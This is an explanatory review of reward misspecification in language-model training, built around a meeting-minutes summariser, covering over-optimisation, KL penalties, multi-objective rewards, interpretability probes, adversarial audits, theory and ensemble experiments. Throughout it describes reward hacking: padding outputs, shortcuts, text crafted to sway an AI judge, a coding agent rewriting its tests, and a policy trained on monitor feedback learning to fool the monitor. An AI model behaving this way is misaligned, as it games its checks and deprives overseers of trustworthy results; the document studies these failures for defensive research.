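# Multi-objective optimisation, interpretability and adversarial auditing as defences against reward misspecification

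## How a single reward goes wrong and three proposed defences

In reinforcement learning, an AI system does something, a grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess the reward is easy to define because the rules determine who won. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a readable report, so developers train language models on a measurable score that stands in for what they want.

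Reward misspecification is the mismatch between that stand-in and the designers' intentions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a misspecified score as one that ranks outputs differently from the real objective. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, describe misgeneralisation as a different problem, in which a system extends possibly correct feedback in unintended ways. With a misspecified reward, the feedback itself is wrong, so even a system that learns from it perfectly will go wrong.

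### A summariser and its reward model

Suppose a housing association is training a language model to summarise the minutes of residents' meetings. The model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every summary it might write for a given set of minutes. The true reward of a summary is how well it serves the residents who read it. Training will produce millions of summaries, too many for residents to judge each one, so the association needs a proxy reward, a score that a machine can compute immediately.

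*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates text, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this recipe to build a summariser of Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The housing association's system copies their design, with invented numbers.

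A reward model gives each summary a single score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often readers will prefer one summary to the other. Equal scores predict an even split. A one-point lead predicts that readers will pick the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time, and a 0.2-point lead predicts 55%.

The association's reward model scores content well, on a scale from 0 to 8, but it has a slight bias towards length, adding 0.2 points for every 50 words. Length was a fair clue to quality in the comparisons the model learned from, because the longer summary usually covered more of the meeting. People judging a complicated text may also mistake length for thoroughness. For the residents, however, a summary loses one point of value for every 50 words beyond the first 100.

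### Why more optimisation first helps and then harms

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for the last step. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it, the policy generates a group of responses to one prompt and the reward model scores each. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from a response. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four summaries, one from early in training and one from later, when every summary already contains everything that matters.

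| Stage | Words | Content | True reward | Proxy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | −1.33 |
| Early | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.47 |
| Early | 100 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 | +0.47 |
| Early | 100 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | +1.33 |
| Late | 100 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | −1.34 |
| Late | 150 | 8 | 7 | 8.6 | −0.45 |
| Late | 200 | 8 | 6 | 8.8 | +0.45 |
| Late | 250 | 8 | 5 | 9.0 | +1.34 |

In the early group, the reward model's bias towards length does no damage. The summaries differ mostly in content, the reward model ranks them as residents would, and training moves the policy towards the best one. In the late group, the summaries differ only in length, and the reward model ranks them in the reverse of the correct order. The advantages are nearly the same size in both groups because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. A length bonus of a few tenths of a point therefore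 changes the policy about as much as a six-point difference in content did earlier. If training continues until summaries reach 500 words, the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is 0.

This is over-optimisation, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what people wanted from it once they start aiming at it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. In the example, the regularity that longer summaries are better held among the summaries people compared, but broke down once training selected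 for length.

The turn also happens because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that superficial correlates of quality dominate the score where examples are sparse. No reader compared two 500-word summaries of a half-hour meeting, so the reward model extrapolates when it scores one.

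An exploit is a specific way of earning proxy reward through a flaw, such as padding in this example. Reward hacking is behaviour that uses an exploit instead of doing what the designers intended. Studies define reward hacking differently, which affects what they count. *RH-Detect* (2026) uses the term broadly, for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation without completing the intended task. A stricter formal tradition reserves it for cases where optimising the proxy makes true performance worse. Only the broad definition covers the 150-word summary in the table, which is padded but has a true reward of 7, still well above the early group's average of 5. It helps to use "reward hacking" for the behaviour and "over-optimisation" for the fall in true reward.

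Padding is also a mild exploit. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of. At the lowest level, it exploits surface features such as length or an agreeable tone. At the second, it takes shortcuts that reach the same score without the work, such as summarising a meeting by inferring the outcome from the agenda. At the third, it exploits the grader itself, for instance with text written to sway a language model acting as judge. At the fourth, it interferes with its environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it has to pass. Developers have reported cases of this kind from their own training runs. The grader can therefore be a test suite or a short checking program rather than a reward model, and the proxy reward it gives can also be wrong.

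### The usual brake

Most developers already limit optimisation with a KL penalty. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each summary, the algorithm subtracts from the score

β × log(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the current policy gives the summary, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Summaries that the starting model would almost never have written become expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the term by the risk that a policy trained on the learned reward alone will exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues used it partly to keep summaries close to those their reward model had seen in training.

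The protection a KL penalty gives depends on its strength, β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known form of the ideal policy under this penalty, which multiplies each summary's original probability by exp(score / β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model wrote a padded 250-word version once for every thousand concise versions with the same content, and the padded version scores 0.6 points higher. With β at 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of about 3, to 3 in a thousand. With β at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues chose for their final policies, the factor is about 163,000, and padded summaries outnumber concise ones by 163 to 1. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction. A strong penalty limits padding, but it limits any genuine improvement worth 0.6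 points just as much, because the formula depends only on the score, not the reason for it.

For this reason researchers also use KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has been applied. Aouad and colleagues write the problem as maximising the proxy reward within a divergence budget. The measure also applies to best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training because the starting model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512. Plotting true reward against this divergence requires a measurable true reward, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges.

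The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy but does not fix the flaw in the reward. The three defences below try to address that flaw, each at a different point in the process.

### Changing what is rewarded

The association could replace its single score with several. There are two separate reasons to do this, though researchers sometimes conflate them.

One reason to use several scores is to cover different goals. A good summary has to include the main decisions, get them right and be easy to read. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately when they evaluated summaries, and a developer could also train on such ratings. A single score hides the difference between a summary that is complete but wrong and one that is right but incomplete. Separate scores preserve that difference, but it can be lost again when they are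 combined into the one number that the training algorithm needs. If a summary gets 9 for coverage and 3 for accuracy, an average gives it 6, while a rule that takes the lowest score gives it 3. Under the second rule, the summary's score rises only if its accuracy improves.

Weights are hard to set even in the simplest case. Suppose the association adds a second reward for brevity that deducts 0.1 points per 50 words. The late summaries in the table now differ by 0.1 points per step instead of 0.2, still in favour of length. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the advantages are exactly the same as before. Among summaries with equal content, and leaving the KL penalty aside, the new reward changes nothing while the deduction is below 0.2. Above 0.2, training favours shorter summaries, and the policy may begin to drop details that earn fewer points than the deduction for their words.

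The other reason to use several rewards is to get several estimates of one goal. Here the association trains an ensemble of five reward models to predict which summary residents would prefer, then combines their scores. It hopes the five will make different mistakes. A garbled summary that happens to suit one model might score 9, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The average is 4.2 and the lowest score is 2, so the summary gets a low combined score whether the association uses the average or the minimum. If all five models learned from the same readers' comparisons, though, they probably all favour longer summaries, and their lowest score for a padded summary will be nearly as high as their average.

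A coverage score and a brevity score can therefore disagree when both are correct, and someone then has to decide on a trade-off. But if two members of an ensemble give the same summary different scores, at least one of them is wrong, and the gap is a warning that the summary lies outside what the reward models have learned to score accurately.

### Changing what is observed

The second defence, interpretability, examines a network's internal processing as well as its output. As a network processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results. Interpretability research tries to read these. Ward and colleagues describe how a person could then give feedback on a system's internal processing as well as its behaviour, and so penalise a misleading answer that looks fine.

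A probe is the simpler of the two main tools. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built one for length inside reward models. They ran concise and wordy versions of the same correct answers through each reward model and recorded the final layer's activations at the last token. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. The probe measures length by how far a new text's activations lie along this direction. Subtracting that component before the reward model computes its score leaves less of the length signal in the score.

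Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of a concept somebody already has in mind, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature if they see a pattern. In principle, one of the named features could represent a flaw that nobody had suspected.

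Neither tool is needed to measure length, since counting words is easy. They would be more useful for concepts with no simple measure, such as "this is a shortcut". Developers can apply them to the reward model, to learn what it responds to, or to the policy, where a probe can flag suspected reward hacking. A language model that reads the policy's output can also do this monitoring. A flag may only alert a person, but if it also feeds into the reward, the monitor becomes another proxy. Ward and colleagues argue that a system trained on such feedback still has an incentive to fool whoever interprets its internals.

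### Changing what is tested before training

Training is a search for high scores, so it tends to find exploits that are within reach. In an adversarial audit, people, or a model trained for the purpose, try to find them sooner by looking for outputs that score well but deserve to score badly.

For the summariser, an auditor could take fifty good summaries, pad each one without adding any facts, and check whether the scores rise. Stiennon and colleagues ran similar checks on their own reward models. For example, they compared a post's title with the same title printed twice, and an original summary with one that swapped the people's roles. An automated auditor runs a search instead of working from a list of ideas. It generates candidates, keeps those with the widest gap between proxy reward and some better judgement of quality, and looks for more like them.

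*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) groups existing defences into limits on optimisation, such as the KL penalty; improvements to the reward model, such as ensembles; and targeted corrections for known artefacts, such as length. Someone must find an artefact before it can be corrected, and audits are meant to do this. But auditors need a judge better than the reward they are testing to tell an exploit from an excellent summary. They can also only search a finite number of outputs, while a training run may try far more, with a policy that improves as it goes.

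### How to judge a defence

The most direct way to measure a defence is to compare the rate of reward hacking, the share of responses that use an exploit, with and without it. The accuracy of that rate depends on the detector, and *RH-Detect* treats reliable detection as a prerequisite for any further intervention. If a monitor catches half of all cases, an observed rate of 2% means a real rate of 4%. The error can grow if the same monitor also supplied the training signal, because training then favours whatever hacking the monitor misses. A separate detector or human inspection provides much better evidence.

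True task performance has to be reported alongside that rate, because a summariser that writes only five words never pads but is useless. Performance can also fall after a bias is corrected. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can redirect the pressure to another that correlates with it, for example from length to an overconfident tone. A fixed set of test summaries may not reveal the change, since the trained policy writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend evaluating the outputs that optimisation produces and tracking flaws that the correction did not target.

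The number of training seeds also matters. A seed is the random starting number that determines which responses a policy tries during training, and a policy cannot learn an exploit it never tries. If half of undefended runs produce a policy that pads its summaries, one run with an ineffective defence has a 50% chance of showing no padding, while five such runs have only about a 3% chance of all showing none. Sampling ten thousand summaries from one trained policy does not solve this problem, because they all come from the same run.

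Finally, it matters whether the researchers knew about the flaw beforehand. In many experiments they plant one on purpose so that they can count exploits exactly and compare defences on equal terms. But a researcher who knows that the reward model favours longer answers can choose a brevity reward, train a length probe or tell the auditors to try padding. The housing association would not have this knowledge, and a defence that works on a planted flaw may do nothing about one that its designers never thought of.

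## What mathematical models say about adding objectives

Theorists study reward misspecification in simplified models where they define the true reward themselves. This lets them prove what extra objectives can fix, but each proof holds only under its model's assumptions. Theorists also disagree about whether an AI system needs more than one reward.

### One number or several

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", where reward is a scalar, a single number at each step. Their example is an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They accepted that agents often have several goals, but held that a scalar can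 represent a weighted combination of them. They also argued that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases, while methods built for special cases rarely generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) countered in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for vector rewards are more general. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors of rewards also handles a single reward, but not the reverse. They agreed that a scalar is sufficient for some abilities, such as imitation, but objected that a weighted sum cannot express every trade-off and that an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting when priorities change. An agent that has learned about each component can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately, and its overseers can see which trade-off it made when something goes wrong. They also compared the pebble collector to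 the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

Silver and colleagues made a claim about what is sufficient for intelligence to emerge, which the safety objection does not refute. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, because separate scores still have to be combined into one number for training. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that algorithms for vector rewards often combine them with a utility function, which is applied to the totals for the whole task, not to each step. Suppose an agent scores 10 and 0 on two goals in its first step, then 0 and 10 in its second. A rule that takes the lower score gives it 0 at each step, but 10 if applied to the totals. A summariser is rewarded only when the summary is finished, so for the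 housing association the dispute is about which formula to use.

### Aggregation rules and the Pareto front

Suppose the association scores summaries for coverage and accuracy, and its model can write four versions.

| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Nobody should choose D, because C is better on both counts. The other three options make up the Pareto front, meaning that no alternative improves on any of them in one respect without being worse in another. Choosing among them requires an aggregation rule.

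A weighted sum gives coverage a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w. Summary A then scores 2 + 8w, B scores 10 − 8w and C always scores 5. At least one of A and B always scores 6 or more, so no choice of weights selects C, even though residents might well prefer it to a summary that is thorough but mostly wrong. Vamplew and colleagues describe such compromises as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards between the extremes.

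Other rules can select C. A worst-case rule selects it because C has the highest minimum score, and so does a threshold rule that requires an accuracy of at least 4 and then maximises coverage. Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, compares summaries on accuracy first and uses coverage only to break ties, so it selects B. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent strict priority, which is true when scores vary continuously. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, however, giving accuracy eleven times the weight of coverage produces the same ranking as strict priority.

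The worst-case rule's choice depends on the units. If the association rescaled coverage to run from 0 to 100, the lowest scores of A, B and C would be 2, 10 and 5, and the rule would choose B instead of C. Vamplew and colleagues describe an alternative, Nash social welfare, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It gives A and B about 4.5 and C 5, and rescaling either score leaves the ranking unchanged. They also describe the generalised Gini rule, which gives lower scores more weight. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher, it gives A and B 4.4 and C 5.

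A developer who wants C also has to apply the rule to each summary before averaging. If the rule is applied to the averages instead, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time looks better than C because it averages 6 for both coverage and accuracy, even though every resident still gets a bad summary.

None of these rules can use a score that the developer left out. Vamplew and colleagues report that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research uses two to four. People care about more than four things, so it matters what happens to the ones left out.

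### What happens to the goals left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Raising an attribute uses up a limited resource, such as money or attention, so once the resource is fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as the resource limit allows.

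Their Theorem 1 applies to any reward that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an included one, and earn more reward, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which a low enough floor guarantees harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete reward, any omitted attribute and any u, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation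 reduces utility to u or below. Conversely, if the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete reward. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resource spent on it adds less utility, while the attributes that the resource is taken from keep falling.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and cannot fall below zero. Utility then starts at 20, its maximum. A robot that maximises the sum of only J attributes raises each of them to 10/√J and lets the others fall to zero, which leaves a utility of 10√J.

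| Attributes in the reward | Final value of each | Final utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Each added objective reduces the loss, but it disappears only when the reward includes all four.

Over-optimisation can be hard to notice because utility may rise before it falls. Suppose instead that revenue and engagement begin at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. A robot rewarded for revenue and engagement can first bring all four attributes to 5, which raises utility to 20, and then continue until utility has dropped to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their simulation of this reward. With three attributes in the reward, utility would end at 17.3, above the initial 16. Theorem 2 allows this, because with a floor of zero the omitted attribute cannot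 fall far enough to cancel the gains.

### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute its reward omits. Every gain in reward is then a gain in utility, provided the reward values the included attributes correctly. But the restriction can block all progress. If diversity and well-being are held at 7, their squares use 98 of the 100 units available, so revenue and engagement cannot both rise above 1.

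The other remedy is to update the reward as the world changes. The person includes in the reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, lets the robot improve them for a while, and then chooses again. Utility is certain to rise only near the state in which the person last chose, so the person has to update the reward before the robot moves too far from it. The robot must also be efficient, lowering an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. Without that assumption, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guarantee.

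Together, the two remedies lead to the best possible state. At each update, the person includes the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resource and freezes the rest. In the recommender example, the first reward could cover revenue, at 1, and diversity, at 7. Their squares total 50, so the robot brings both to 5 and utility rises from 16 to 18. The next reward does the same for engagement and well-being, bringing utility to 20, which no fixed reward with three attributes can achieve.

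However, the person has to know every attribute and its current value to choose the pairs. The robot has to hold constant the attributes that were too difficult to include in its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is a hard problem in itself.

### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Even a complete list of attributes is not enough if the weights are wrong. Suppose the recommender's reward includes all four attributes but gives revenue three times the weight of each of the others. Maximising this reward under the same limit brings revenue to 8.7 and each of the others to 2.9, for a utility of 17.3, exactly the same as when one attribute is left out.

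*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It considers continuous rewards that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off differently from how people do. When the feasible states are bounded, some such reward drives utility to η or below if and only if some point on the Pareto front has utility η or below. In the recommender example, the worst point on the front has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero. A reward that includes every attribute can therefore still lower utility from 20 to 10, as much as a reward with a single attribute can, but not to zero. A state with all four attributes at zero is not on the front, because the robot could improve all of them at once.

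Cross and colleagues also examine how closely a reward must agree with human values across all states. In their example, two trains approach two switches, and people value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A reward that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash is correct for 75% of the states, yet fully optimising it causes the crash. They prove that when people rate no state as perfect, any requirement loose enough to permit one wrong state also permits a catastrophic reward. They acknowledge that these theorems show only that bad rewards exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

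### When two different rewards never conflict

A developer could settle for a proxy reward that is incomplete but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

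Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, adding the bedroom to the proxy makes the pair unhackable, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

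That safety disappears once the robot can choose actions with probabilities between 0 and 1. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom every day has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2. A policy that cleans the attic and kitchen every day and the bedroom on 99% of days has a proxy reward of 1.99 and a true reward of 2.99. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, even though both policies are close to the maximum proxy reward.

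Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the available policies include an open set, meaning that the robot can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two nontrivial rewards rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. The result also holds for near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets contain open sets too.

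A weighted sum of several rewards is itself a reward, so the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers the worst-case rule when the rule is applied to each finished summary. Neither method is safe in this sense unless its combined score ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement of this result. When each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. This condition excludes only unusual cases, so it has little practical effect.

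Neither the result for finite sets of policies nor the result for open sets clearly applies to a language model. Training adjusts the model's probabilities continuously, so its policies are not a finite set. But the model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot adjust the probability of each text independently, and the policies it can reach may not include an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that either conclusion can hold for infinite sets of this kind.

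The definition is also very strict, because a single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small it is and however unlikely training is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The theorem offers little help to a developer choosing between three objectives and four, because it classifies nearly every imperfect reward as hackable.

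### How much correlation is worth

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. They start from a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

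The housing association's reward model fits this description. Its scores correlate with the true reward at above 0.999 across the four early summaries, but at −1 across the four later ones, which differ only in length. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic on a motorway, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. The trained cars raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so the drivers waiting there never reach their destinations.

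Their main theorem limits how badly this can go. Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. The true reward is certain to improve as long as χ² stays below P² / (1 − r²).

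This lets us calculate how much each added objective helps. If the recommender's four attributes vary independently and equally under the base policy, the sum of J of them has a correlation of √J / 2 with the true total. For a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the policy can safely reach a divergence of 5.3 with one attribute, 8 with two and 16 with three. With all four, the correlation is 1 and there is no limit. Adding objectives therefore lets the developer optimise further, but again only the complete list removes the risk.

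Even a χ² divergence of 16 allows little departure from the base policy, since a policy reaches it by confining itself to a style that the base policy used in one response out of 17. If the style appeared once in a thousand responses, χ² is 999, while the KL divergence, which developers usually penalise, is only 6.9. At one in a million, the figures are 999,999 and 13.8. Because χ² rises much faster as behaviour becomes unusual, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising it instead. They also recommend measuring it over the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses, since a small change in insulin doses, for example, can eventually lead to very different glucose levels.

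They tested this in five environments with five seeds each. In a glucose-control simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training without a penalty lowered it to −599, and a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. Their χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training directly on the true reward. The advantage was much smaller for a language model, where the χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer would not be able to see.

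### Training against the worst plausible reward

The worst-case rule can also apply to rewards that nobody has written down. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst reward has an exact formula for any given policy. Using the same symbols as before, training maximises

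r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

The expression is a tighter lower bound on the gain in true reward than Laidlaw and colleagues'. However, both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one does not guarantee a gain for any policy that the old one didn't already cover. It does give a more accurate estimate of the worst case and a different target for training.

Across the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true reward. The better worst-case reward is partly to be expected, since Liu and colleagues' method optimises for it. They excluded runs from the worst-case figures when the policy reached situations that the base policy never visited, and reported separately how often this happened. But a new exploit may well occur in such situations, where the correlation puts no limit on the true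 reward.

In a second version, they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features leave the policy most exposed. The advantage shrank when they evaluated policies on features missing from training, so this version also depends on a complete list of features.

### Where real training departs from the models

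Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot's reward measures each included attribute exactly. In practice, a developer who adds an objective usually adds another imperfect grader. A recommender rewarded for survey-reported well-being could learn to send the surveys just after a funny video. Adding a fourth attribute removes the remaining loss in their model, but in real training it may also introduce a new exploit. The model also doesn't cover ensembles, whose benefit depends on how independent their members' errors are.

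The resource limit may not bind at first either, because early in training a summariser can often improve on several goals at once, including omitted ones. The theorems apply after those easy gains run out and optimisation continues to its end, whereas real training stops at some point and usually includes a KL penalty. We can't tell from them whether a particular run will stop before the true reward starts to fall.

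The correlation methods account for limited optimisation, but they require a value for r, which can't be calculated exactly without the true reward. A developer can estimate r by asking people to judge a sample of the base policy's outputs, but a sample of a few thousand will probably miss an exploit that appears once in a million. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control, and they say there is no principled way to choose r yet.

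## Experiments that combine several estimates of the same goal

Only experiments can show how often the members of an ensemble make the same mistake. These experiments need a true reward, but having people judge every output at every stage of training would be far too expensive.

### A large reward model in place of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by treating the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. They never optimised the language model against the gold score, but they could calculate that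 score for any response.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d is a square root, the whole gain has gone once the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

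Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to allow one more unit of divergence. Training several reward models on the comparisons already collected would be much cheaper,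 if it gave the same protection.

### The first tests of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with ensembles of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The five learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. In half of the experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons because human judges disagree at about that rate.

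They compared three aggregation rules. The first takes the mean of the five scores and the second takes the lowest. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalises a response more when its scores differ more. The garbled summary from the earlier example, with scores of 9, 3, 4, 3 and 2, has a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 6.16. With a multiplier of 0.5, its score under the third rule is 1.1.

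With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% better than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation. Taking the mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one reward model that badly overrates a response can raise the average.

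Coste and colleagues also ran a harder test, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not end it. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 ended it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. In the noisy runs, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding responses that some of the reward models overrated.

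### What a simulated true reward cannot show

These results concern the gap between a small reward model and a larger "gold" model. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want. Human judges sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgements would probably score this behaviour highly, and the experiment would then count it as an improvement.

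If the housing association tested its summariser with a gold model that also favours length, padding would raise both the proxy score and the gold score, and the gold score might never fall, however long the summaries became. The gold model can also score responses too low. Heavily optimised responses are unlike any in the human comparisons used to train it, so its scores for them are also extrapolations, and part of a measured fall may come from its mistakes.

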